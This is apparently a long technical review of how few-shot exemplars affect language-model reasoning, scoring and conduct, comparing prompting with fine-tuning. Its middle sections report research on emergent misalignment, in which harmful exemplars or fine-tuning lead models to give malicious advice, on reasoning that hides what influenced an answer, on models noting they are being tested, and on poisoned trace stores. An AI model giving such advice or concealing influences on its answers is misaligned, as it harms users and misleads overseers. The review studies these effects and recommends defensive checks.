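Much of the software that scores GSM8K takes the last number in the model's output as its answer. Cheng and colleagues found this rule in two open-source test programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct. Their prompts told the model to put its final answer in a box, but the boxed answer isn't always the last number in the output. In one case, the model correctly put 6 in the box, but the software recorded 12.

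With this scoring, a prompt with eight exemplars scored higher than one with none, because models that had seen exemplars tended to end their answers in the expected format. When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the answer from the box instead, the prompt without exemplars scored highest.

Under the original scoring, they also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx", first the questions, then the solutions as well except for the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each stage and, with everything replaced, returned to the level without exemplars. Even the closing phrase alone helped somewhat, so the exemplars seem to have helped largely by showing the model how to end its answer.

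Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, scored the same solutions in two ways. One method searched for four hash signs followed by a number, which is how GSM8K's own solutions end. The other asked the model to state its final answer as a single number. With random exemplars from the dataset, Qwen2.5-7B had these scores:

| Exemplars | Accuracy by pattern search | Answers the search couldn't read | Accuracy when asked for the number |
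|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

Accuracy in the first column rose from 3% to 81% only because the model learned to write the hash signs. The last column shows that its solutions didn't improve and may have become slightly worse.

Asking the model for its answer isn't perfectly neutral either, since it gives the model another chance to correct a mistake, but that is a small problem compared with throwing away 96.5% of the answers. A simple safeguard is to count the unreadable answers for every prompt and distrust any comparison where the counts differ.

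### What exemplars add once the scoring is right

With the corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues compared eight exemplars with none on GSM8K and MATH. They tried random exemplars and six ways of selecting them, including by similarity, variety and number of solution steps. For models such as Qwen2.5-72B, most combinations did no better than the prompt without exemplars, and many did worse. When they varied the number of exemplars, the occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful.

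Exemplars still clearly improved weaker and older models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B), but Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than Llama 2 7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned from many worked solutions in training, so a few more in the prompt add nothing new.

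They also considered whether standard exemplars might be too easy for strong models. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 and from Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger ordinary model, generally worked better than the standard exemplars. In a few cases they beat the prompt without exemplars, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. But the gains were small, and the models didn't imitate the way R1 checks its own work.

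The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Pushkin and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K with several prompts, and averaged the results over ten runs with different random exemplars:

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight exemplars from the dataset | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
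| Eight of the model's own traces | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| Eight of its own traces, written after the sentence | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

Llama scored 12.5 points higher with exemplars from the dataset than with the bare question, but 1.6 points lower than with one generic sentence. Without a prompt to reason first, Llama sometimes states an answer and reasons afterwards, but the prompt doesn't need exemplars to prevent this.

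Mathstral, which Mistral trained specially for maths, lost almost 11 points with exemplars from the dataset. Using its own traces as exemplars instead removed nearly all of this loss, which suggests that the problem was the dataset's style rather than exemplars in general. Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An exemplar shows a model how to reason, but it also makes the model adapt to a style and format that aren't its own. A model that already reasons well has little to gain from the guidance.

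Qwen's results fit this idea. Its accuracy with eight exemplars fell from 86.4% to 82.7% when Pushkin and colleagues added an explicit instruction about the answer format. However, the text of their paper overstates how much exemplars hurt Qwen. It gives 83.4% as the best score with exemplars from the dataset, but without the format instruction Qwen reached 87.6% with four exemplars, only one point below its score with the bare question.

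The largest advantage that any exemplars in the table had over the generic sentence was 3 points, for Llama with 16 of its own traces (84.4% compared with 81.4%). These results come from small 2024 models tested on school maths, so they show little about tasks where an exemplar contains information the model lacks, such as the commands a simulated household accepts.

### What corrupted exemplars can show

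In 2022, researchers found that the correctness of exemplars mattered surprisingly little. Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels did little harm in classification and multiple-choice tasks. They concluded that exemplars mainly show the model the possible answers, the kind of input text and the format. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang, Min and colleagues gave models exemplars with invalid reasoning and still got most of the accuracy that valid reasoning produced. The steps' relevance to the question and sensible order mattered more than their validity.

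These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because they used models from the time of GPT-3. Cheng and colleagues ran similar experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced half the words in the solutions with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most cases accuracy hardly changed. With half the words replaced, the largest model sometimes did slightly better than with intact solutions.

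The old and new results look similar but support different conclusions. In 2022, exemplars with reasoning raised accuracy a great deal, and exemplars with invalid reasoning preserved most of that gain, so much of it had to come from the exemplars' form. In the newer tests, intact exemplars added almost nothing, so there was little gain for corruption to remove. We can therefore learn little about the reasoning traces by corrupting them unless the intact exemplars beat a prompt without exemplars.

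Correctness can still matter where exemplars do help, as Wan and colleagues' results with filtered traces suggest.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars, but their own counts for Llama 3.1 8B make "ignore" seem too strong for that model. Its accuracy was almost the same with and without exemplars, but 183 questions changed between right and wrong. The software always picked the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Many of them may be due to general fragility, but the exemplars clearly influenced the output. Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the exemplars little attention weight, but this is weak evidence that it ignored them, because a small weight on an important token can still affect the answer.

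### Correct traces that lower accuracy

The standard exemplars for GSM8K are short and were written for weaker models, so the long traces of a strong reasoning model seem a natural alternative. In *From Harm to Help*, Haonan Wang, Liang and colleagues tried traces by DeepSeek-R1 from a collection of 114,000 solved problems, using embeddings to retrieve those most similar to each test question. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The test questions came from the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

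Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and it fell further as they added exemplars:

| Exemplars | Drop on AIME 2025 | Drop on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 6–16% | 1–5% |
| Three | up to 35% | 4–8% |

If these figures are percentage points, the models solved roughly two to five fewer of the 30 AIME problems with one exemplar, and the worst-affected model solved ten or eleven fewer with three. A drop of two problems in a single comparison could easily be chance, but all five models are unlikely to have done worse on both tests by chance.

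The result is also evidence against a simple version of the idea that reading exemplars works like training. Two of the models had already been trained on R1's traces, so under that idea, more R1 traces in the prompt should have done little harm.

To find out where the harm arises, Haonan Wang and colleagues split the process into the same two factors as the formula for traces in the first section. With $z$ for the trace that the model writes,

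$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D).$$

Exemplars can make a good trace less probable, or they can mislead the model when it turns its trace into an answer.

Haonan Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which this goes wrong, based on individual cases. In one, mentioned earlier, the model copies steps from an exemplar that looks similar. In their main example, the exemplar splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The new question is about arranging the same digits into a number divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, which they count as a step wrongly copied from the exemplar.

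But that conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 if the two sums are equal or differ by a multiple of 11. The eight digits add up to 36, which is even, so the difference between the sums must also be even. It can be at most 26 − 10 = 16, so it must be 0, and both sums are 18. The model may have taken the step from the exemplar without a proper reason, but the step can't have made its answer wrong.

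One of their chemistry cases is more convincing. The exemplar followed a chain of reactions from one compound to the next, and the new question also had a chain of compounds, labelled A to E. The model guessed the type of compound A from the familiar pattern and overlooked measurements in the question that indicated a different type.

In the other kind of failure, the model doesn't transfer a method that would have helped. One exemplar's solution turns a rule about neighbours into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The new question is about choosing seats in a row of 16 chairs so that no chosen chair has a chosen chair on both sides. The right approach is to list the forbidden groups of three. Instead, the model applied a much stricter rule, that no two chosen chairs could be next to each other.

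These cases show what can happen, but not how often. In Yan and colleagues' count, described earlier, facts carried over from the exemplar explained only about a tenth of the failures. Their exemplars were short and their questions easier, so the proportions may well differ here.

Some of the large drop with three exemplars could also have a simpler cause, which is that answers were cut off. The traces retrieved for the AIME averaged 6,142 tokens and their final answers another 751, so three exemplars take up about 21,000 tokens. Haonan Wang and colleagues list a maximum context length of 32,000 tokens, which normally has to hold both the prompt and the output. That would leave the model about 11,000 tokens to reason about a competition problem, and reasoning models often need more. On GPQA, the traces were only half as long, and the drops were smaller too.

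### Removing the exemplars before the answer

Haonan Wang and colleagues first tried a quick fix, removing the exemplar from the prompt after the model had written its trace. The model then answered from the question and the trace alone. This replaces $p(y \mid x, z, D)$ with $p(y \mid x, z)$ and leaves the first factor unchanged.

As a made-up example, suppose a model writes a good trace 70% of the time without an exemplar and 60% of the time with one. Suppose also that a good trace leads to a right answer 95% of the time without the exemplar and 90% of the time with it, and that a bad trace never leads to one.

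| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No exemplar | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% |
| Exemplar in view throughout | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% |
| Exemplar removed before the answer | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% |

The real results followed the same order. The fix did better than an ordinary prompt with one exemplar but still did worse than a prompt with none. The answering stage is the same as it is without exemplars, so the remaining loss must come from the traces.

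Their full method, *Insight-to-Solve*, therefore keeps the exemplar's trace away from the model while it writes its own:

1. The model compares the new question with the exemplar's question and notes similarities and differences, without solving anything.
2. It reads the exemplar's solution together with this comparison and extracts only the ideas that should carry over.
3. It solves the new question with the comparison and these ideas in its prompt, but without the exemplar's solution.

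An extended version, Insight-to-Solve+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests a correction to its trace, checks the suggestion and revises the trace. The extracted ideas are similar to entries in a behaviour handbook, but the model writes new ones for each question.

The method makes several extra calls to the model, and extra calls can raise accuracy without any exemplar. A fair comparison is a majority vote, in which the model answers the question several times and the most common answer wins. These are averages over five runs:

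| Test and model | One answer | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | Insight-to-Solve+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 55.2% |
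| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Insight-to-Solve beat a single answer in every row, so an exemplar can at least be made harmless. Its advantage over a vote of three answers was always less than one problem on AIME and at most 0.2 points on GPQA. A vote of 32 beat the extended version in four of the six rows. These comparisons are only approximate because Haonan Wang and colleagues matched the methods by the number of calls that include the question, not by tokens.

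GPT-4.1's accuracy on the AIME rose from 34.0% to 48.0%, a gain of about four problems. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so it might benefit from almost any procedure that makes it produce longer reasoning. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on the AIME, which is less than one problem, and 1.7 points on GPQA.

On 500 open-ended questions from many subjects, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 57.7% to 66.6%, but the two smaller models gained only 0.4 and 2.1 points. GPT-4.1 both wrote the reference answers for these questions and judged the results, so the scores are less reliable than those for maths.

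Running the same three steps with an unrelated exemplar would show whether the exemplars contribute anything. Without this test, we can't rule out that much of the gain comes from the extra thinking.

### Why 128 exemplars helped and three did harm

These losses seem to contradict Chung and colleagues' finding that reasoning models improve with up to 128 worked solutions. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

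| | Chung and colleagues | *From Harm to Help* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exemplars | 16 to 128 | 1 to 3 |
| Traces | The datasets' own solutions, at most about 1,000 tokens each on average | Long traces by DeepSeek-R1, about 6,100 tokens on average for the AIME |
| Selection | The same set for every question | Most similar to each question |
| Maths problems | GSM8K and subjects from MATH | AIME 2025 |
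| Baseline | Fewer exemplars | No exemplars |

The baseline is probably the most important difference. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems without exemplars, 66% with 16 and 73% with 128. A researcher who uses the score without exemplars as the baseline would correctly report that exemplars do harm, while one who starts from 16 would correctly report that more exemplars help. The 66% and 73% are close to Qwen3-14B's actual scores on geometry. The 80% is invented but not implausible, since the much smaller Qwen3-4B solved 78.4% of 500 MATH problems without exemplars in Li, Li and colleagues' experiments with SEAM. That test covered all subjects and used different settings, so it can't replace a run of Qwen3-14B on the same geometry problems without exemplars.

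Choosing similar exemplars probably contributed to the losses too, since it also hurt performance in Chung and colleagues' reasoning tests. *From Harm to Help* doesn't compare similar exemplars with random ones, so its losses could come from long traces in general or from misleading similarity. Cheng and colleagues did make that comparison and found little difference, but their traces were short.

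The length of the traces can help or hurt. A report on the language model *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests of *base models*, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. On 500 problems from MATH, exemplars with longer traces generally raised the models' scores. On harder problems, exemplars could limit how long the models reasoned, so the tests on those problems used prompts without exemplars. Some base models, including GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse than others on those tests.

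Exemplar length may explain why difficulty matters, since a model's reasoning tends to be about as long as the exemplars in its prompt. Short exemplars save tokens on easy problems, as when Qwen3-14B wrote shorter traces with 128 exemplars, but they can make the model stop too early on hard ones. Very long exemplars avoid this but use up the context window and contain more wrong material for the model to copy.

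Style alone doesn't explain the conflict. Mathstral did much better with its own traces than with the dataset's, and Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern. But the models DeepSeek trained on R1's traces got worse when given more of those traces.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The most useful missing experiment would be to repeat Chung and colleagues' tests without exemplars, which would be easy to do.

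### What developers recommend

Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to its Gemini models, gives the strongest advice in favour of exemplars. It recommends always including a few, but warns that too many can make the model stick to them too closely. It treats examples mainly as a way to control format, wording and scope. In one illustration, Gemini had to choose the better of two explanations of snow. It chose the longer one when the prompt had no examples, and the shorter one when the prompt included two examples in which the shorter explanation won. The examples changed the model's criterion for a good answer but didn't teach it to reason.

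The guide also says that clear examples can make instructions unnecessary. Google's *Include few-shot examples*, from its cloud documentation, instead tells users to always add clear instructions, because the model might otherwise pick up an unintended pattern. The snow prompt shows why this is sensible, since it doesn't indicate whether the shorter explanations won because they were short or for some other reason.

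OpenAI's guide for o3 and o4-mini suggests adding a few examples when the output requirements are complex, but warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions can lead to poor results. *Prompt engineering*, a more general OpenAI guide written around GPT-5.5, presents examples as a way to steer a model without fine-tuning it. Its sample prompt contains product reviews labeled positive, negative or neutral, with no reasoning. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, covers writing style, finishing tasks and coding, but gives no advice on exemplars.

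Only Anthropic gives current advice on exemplars for the reasoning itself. In its guide, Anthropic says that worked examples influence how Claude thinks through similar problems, and recommends presenting each one as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. It also says that a general instruction to think thoroughly often works better than a written step-by-step plan.

This differs slightly from Anthropic's 2025 advice to put sample reasoning in the prompt between special tags. The newer format describes the method instead of reproducing a whole train of thought, much like the ideas that Insight-to-Solve extracts from an exemplar. None of these recommendations comes with test results, so they are a reasonable starting point but can't replace a comparison on the developer's own task.

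## How exemplars change a model's conduct beyond the task

Exemplars can change a model's tone, persona and advice, even on subjects the exemplars don't cover. Developers sometimes want this, but a few harmful exemplars can make some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. An accidental pattern in harmless exemplars can also bias a model's answers without appearing in its explanations.

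### Turning a base model into an assistant

A base model often responds to a question by repeating it or inventing more questions, because it has only learned to continue text. Developers normally fix this with further training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, a method called URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful and harmless assistant, then gives the same three exemplars for every question. The example answers engage with the question, often list several points, and end with a friendly summary. In one exemplar, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive.

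GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored 4.63 and 4.74, slightly more than the versions their developers had trained as assistants (4.44 and 4.67). The base version of Llama 2 7B scored slightly less than its assistant version (4.33 compared with 4.47). But its safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare prompt to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 with eight exemplars. Exemplars in a plain style raised it only to 1.97, but that prompt also lacked the description of the assistant, so the style may not explain the whole difference.

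Lin and colleagues also fed the trained models' answers to the base models, token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the base model's most probable token was the one the trained model had chosen. Most of the differences were in stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However" and "cannot", so they concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches a style. The test probably overstates the similarity, because the base model was continuing text that the trained model had begun. A single different word can also change the whole answer, as when an early "cannot" turns help into a refusal.

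Later tests were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up and scores each answer out of 10:

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: trained version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
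| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The follow-up scores are low partly because URIAL's exemplars all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second question and answer to each exemplar, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the trained version's 7.73. They also fine-tuned base models on the same kind of single-question examples they put in prompts. More examples improved the fine-tuned models' follow-up answers but made the prompted models' answers worse.

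URIAL's settings for generating text also contributed to its scores. With those settings and no exemplars, Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on the first answer, compared with 6.99 with URIAL and 8.06 for the trained version. The exemplars that helped seem to have done so mainly through the style of their answers. Deleting only the example questions gave 6.94, but swapping in answers to questions of a different type gave 4.13, far worse than using no exemplars.

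### Harmful exemplars and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Afonin and colleagues reported the same effect from exemplars alone and explained it as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context.

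In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what in such a prompt causes the effect. Their exemplars showed an assistant giving reckless advice on personal finance or extreme sports. With eight exemplars in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 other questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers. About 30% were coherent but clearly misaligned. When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, the rate was below 1%. The rate was higher with the assistant exemplars in each of ten sets, and human raters confirmed the difference.

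Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, but the rate hardly fell on 35 questions that involved neither (28.6% with the finance exemplars and 31.4% with the sports ones). In one case, the model was asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad and recommended cutting off the person's social support.

The effect appeared only when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue. Labelling the same questions and answers as bad examples kept the rate near zero. Telling the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate to 54.3%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents were equally long but contained sensible advice.

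The choice of model matters at least as much. Grok 4.1 also gave more misaligned answers after harmful exemplars, though the gap was only about 11 points. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Several smaller open models resisted even 128 exemplars, mostly by refusing to answer or becoming incoherent. In Gemini, the finance exemplars worked best in sets of two to eight, and larger sets led to more refusals, unlike the steady rise with the number of exemplars that Bigelow and colleagues measured for other personas. (Attackers have also used long series of harmful exchanges to weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.)

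Exemplars can disturb a model's reasoning even when its answers stay the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) preceded each question to Qwen3.5-9B with 100 exchanges in which the model appeared to have given harmful medical advice. The model answered 194 medical questions, none harmfully, and was no more inclined to seek extra resources or power for itself. But it left another 46 medical questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, which never happened with correct exemplars. On 75% of the questions, its reasoning also mentioned being tested, compared with 39% after correct exemplars. The harmful exemplars may have looked so odd that the model used up its tokens trying to make sense of them.

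### The same effect from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning did change the answers of Kaplan's model. To measure the shift, Kaplan counted how often the model declined options that would expand its own resources or influence. These are the changes relative to a version trained on correct medical advice:

| Share of harmful advice in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
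| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

When three-quarters of the data was harmful, reasoning before the answer hid nearly all of the shift in the model's conduct. The test with exemplars also had reasoning on, so it doesn't rule out a similar hidden shift.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health or law, and the model gave malicious answers in other fields. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, and its reasoning sometimes included the name of the persona it had adopted, such as a "bad boy".

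The effects of fine-tuning may spread differently from those of a prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the harmful training data. After training, the model gave less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They found no such trend when they used a prompt to give the model an evil persona instead. A persona prompt differs from a set of exemplars, but Gemini's nearly constant rate on unrelated subjects in Liu and colleagues' test fits the prompt results better than the fine-tuning results.

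Deleting harmful exemplars from the prompt ends their direct effect. A fine-tuned model needs more training to undo the harm, though not necessarily much. In experiments by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of training on insecure code. However, text that a model wrote under the influence of bad exemplars can still affect it after they are deleted, because earlier messages in a conversation go back into the prompt, and an agent that stores its own successful attempts may later retrieve them as exemplars.

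### Accidental patterns and what models admit

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice exemplars so that the correct one was always "A". The models tested then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the chosen answer without mentioning the pattern.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested early reasoning models with a similar trick. Their exemplars had a black square next to each correct option, but in the new question the square was next to an option that could be wrong. They looked only at cases where the square changed the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the square's influence in 3% of these cases, the highest rate among the non-reasoning models. The reasoning models did so more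 often, but still in a minority of cases: 17% for the Qwen model, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35% for the Gemini model.

Newer models seem less easily influenced by such patterns. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three medical exemplars whose answer was always "B". When "B" was wrong on the new question, the models picked it only 1–2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but it had hardly any influence on the answers. The pattern was also weak, because with four options, three exemplars share the same letter by chance in one prompt out of 16.

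Ordinary exemplar sets can still cause trouble. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst position. All the models answered without their long reasoning mode:

| Model | No exemplars | Five exemplars without traces | "Let's think step by step" | Five exemplars with traces |
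|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

A standard set of exemplars without reasoning traces made Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2 much more sensitive to answer position. One possible cause is an uneven distribution of correct answer letters among the exemplars. Having the models reason before answering generally kept the gap between positions small, but GPT-5.2's gap more than doubled when the prompt included exemplars with traces.

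Most recent research on whether models' explanations mention such influences uses explicit hints instead of exemplars. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude followed it 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in about half of the cases.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint and counted only the answers that a hint had changed. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the six kinds of hint, the lowest rate was 35.5%, for a false reminder that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is probably the hint most like an exemplar, because developers often insert exemplars as earlier exchanges with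 the model.

Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Counting words is a crude measure, and a short answer has less room to mention the hint. Still, a developer who reads only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements, and even full traces omit many influences on the answer.

### Checks for a store of traces

Because a model's explanations often leave out what influenced its output, developers need to check the exemplars themselves for accidental patterns. They can compare the position of the correct answer, the length and tone of the traces, and whether the assistant ever refuses, asks a question or disagrees with the user. If the assistant agrees in every exemplar, the model may learn to agree. Balancing the letters of the correct answers across the whole store isn't enough when software retrieves only a few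 exemplars per question, since those few can still mostly share the same letter. Keeping only traces with correct answers isn't enough either, because an agent can complete its task and still delete files it shouldn't have touched.

The finished prompt also needs a test on questions unrelated to the task, with and without the exemplars. The test has to be fairly large, because a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 independent questions ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Kaplan's results suggest scoring different kinds of conduct separately, because an overall score for seven of them didn't change when individual scores did. They also suggest counting unanswered questions and testing with reasoning both on and off, if the product allows both.

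Finally, developers should control who can add to the trace store. Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half harmful and half safe, and automatically retrieved eight for each question. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the answers to on-topic finance questions and 2.6% of those to sports questions were unsafe. When it presented them as behaviour to continue, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. Exemplars are always behaviour to continue, so a bad entry in a trace store could do more harm than the same text in a document library.

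In another test, a system message that marked harmful text as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero. That works for documents and web pages, but not for exemplars that developers want the model to follow. Developers should therefore review text from users, websites or tools before adding it to the store. If they also record where each trace came from and which exemplars were in the prompt when the model wrote it, they can delete an exemplar that turns out to be harmful and check the traces it may have influenced.

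## Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A developer who has collected good reasoning traces can put some of them in the prompt or train the model on all of them. Studies disagree about which works better, partly because many compared different models or gave one method far more data than the other. Most also tested classification or made-up facts, so they provide limited evidence about reasoning patterns.

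### Accuracy with matched data

In 2022 the case for fine-tuning looked strong. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, using 20 to 70 labelled examples per dataset. Its fine-tuning method, T-Few, trains only a few vectors that rescale the numbers inside the model. Where the original model uses a vector $x$, the adapted one uses $l \odot x$, which multiplies each entry of $x$ by the matching entry of $l$. Every entry of $l$ starts at 1, so the adapted model initially behaves like the original.

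These are median accuracies on nine datasets, which covered tasks such as completing stories and judging whether one sentence implies another:

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T0, 11 billion parameters | No examples | 66.9% |
| T0, 11 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 72.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Exemplars in the prompt | 66.6% |

The fine-tuned model beat one 16 times its size, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. T0, the model that was fine-tuned, had already been trained on many other tasks written as prompts, and it matched GPT-3 without seeing any examples. Liu and colleagues also tried exemplars with T0 and found that it did worse with them than without. But T0 was a poor model for testing exemplars because its training had prepared it to answer without them.

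Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, made a fairer comparison by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and giving each method 16 examples. When the test questions resembled the examples, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the results of both varied a lot with the choice of examples. Fine-tuning kept improving with up to 128 examples, which was more than a prompt could hold. OPT's context window is only 2,048 tokens, and even 32 examples from one of the datasets didn't fit.

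A year later, Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their tasks contained a hidden shortcut. In the expression (8)+(0)*(0-6+9-6), for example, the second bracket always equals zero, so the model can ignore everything after it. They fine-tuned models on 1,600 examples and compared them with the original models given up to 32 exemplars. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning and then with exemplars:

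| Model | Expressions | Reading code | City connections | True-or-false logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 88.2% / 48.2% | 78.7% / 80.9% | 52.5% / 98.0% | 64.1% / 68.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.3% / 67.9% | 72.0% / 86.8% | 78.8% / 98.0% | 41.7% / 79.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.2% / 76.3% | 72.0% / 82.8% | 72.5% / 90.9% | 54.5% / 74.3% |

All seven models that Yin and colleagues tested did better with exemplars than with fine-tuning on the last three tasks. The paper describes fine-tuning's advantage on expressions as slight and limited to Qwen models, but it was 40 points for Yi-6B.

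The fine-tuning was also weak. Training made only one pass over each model's data, and it lowered Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on the logic task from 71.9% to 41.7%. Yin and colleagues argue that more training wouldn't have helped, since accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps. But the learning rate was falling by then, which could also have caused the plateau.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out the single fine-tuning pass through the data and set out to compare the methods on equal terms. They invented formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a grammar, so that no model could have seen them in pretraining. One rule turns a symbol into either "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability, and higher rules arrange such pieces into longer strings. They gave each method the same strings and compared the methods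 at their best settings, with up to 50 passes for fine-tuning.

They didn't compare the loss directly, because it also depends on the prompt and on the model's parameters. Instead they tested whether a model finds correct strings more probable than strings with one mistake. If $s$ is a random correct string, $\tilde{s}$ a random incorrect one and $L$ the average loss per token, the score is

$$\text{AUC} = P\bigl(L(s) < L(\tilde{s})\bigr).$$

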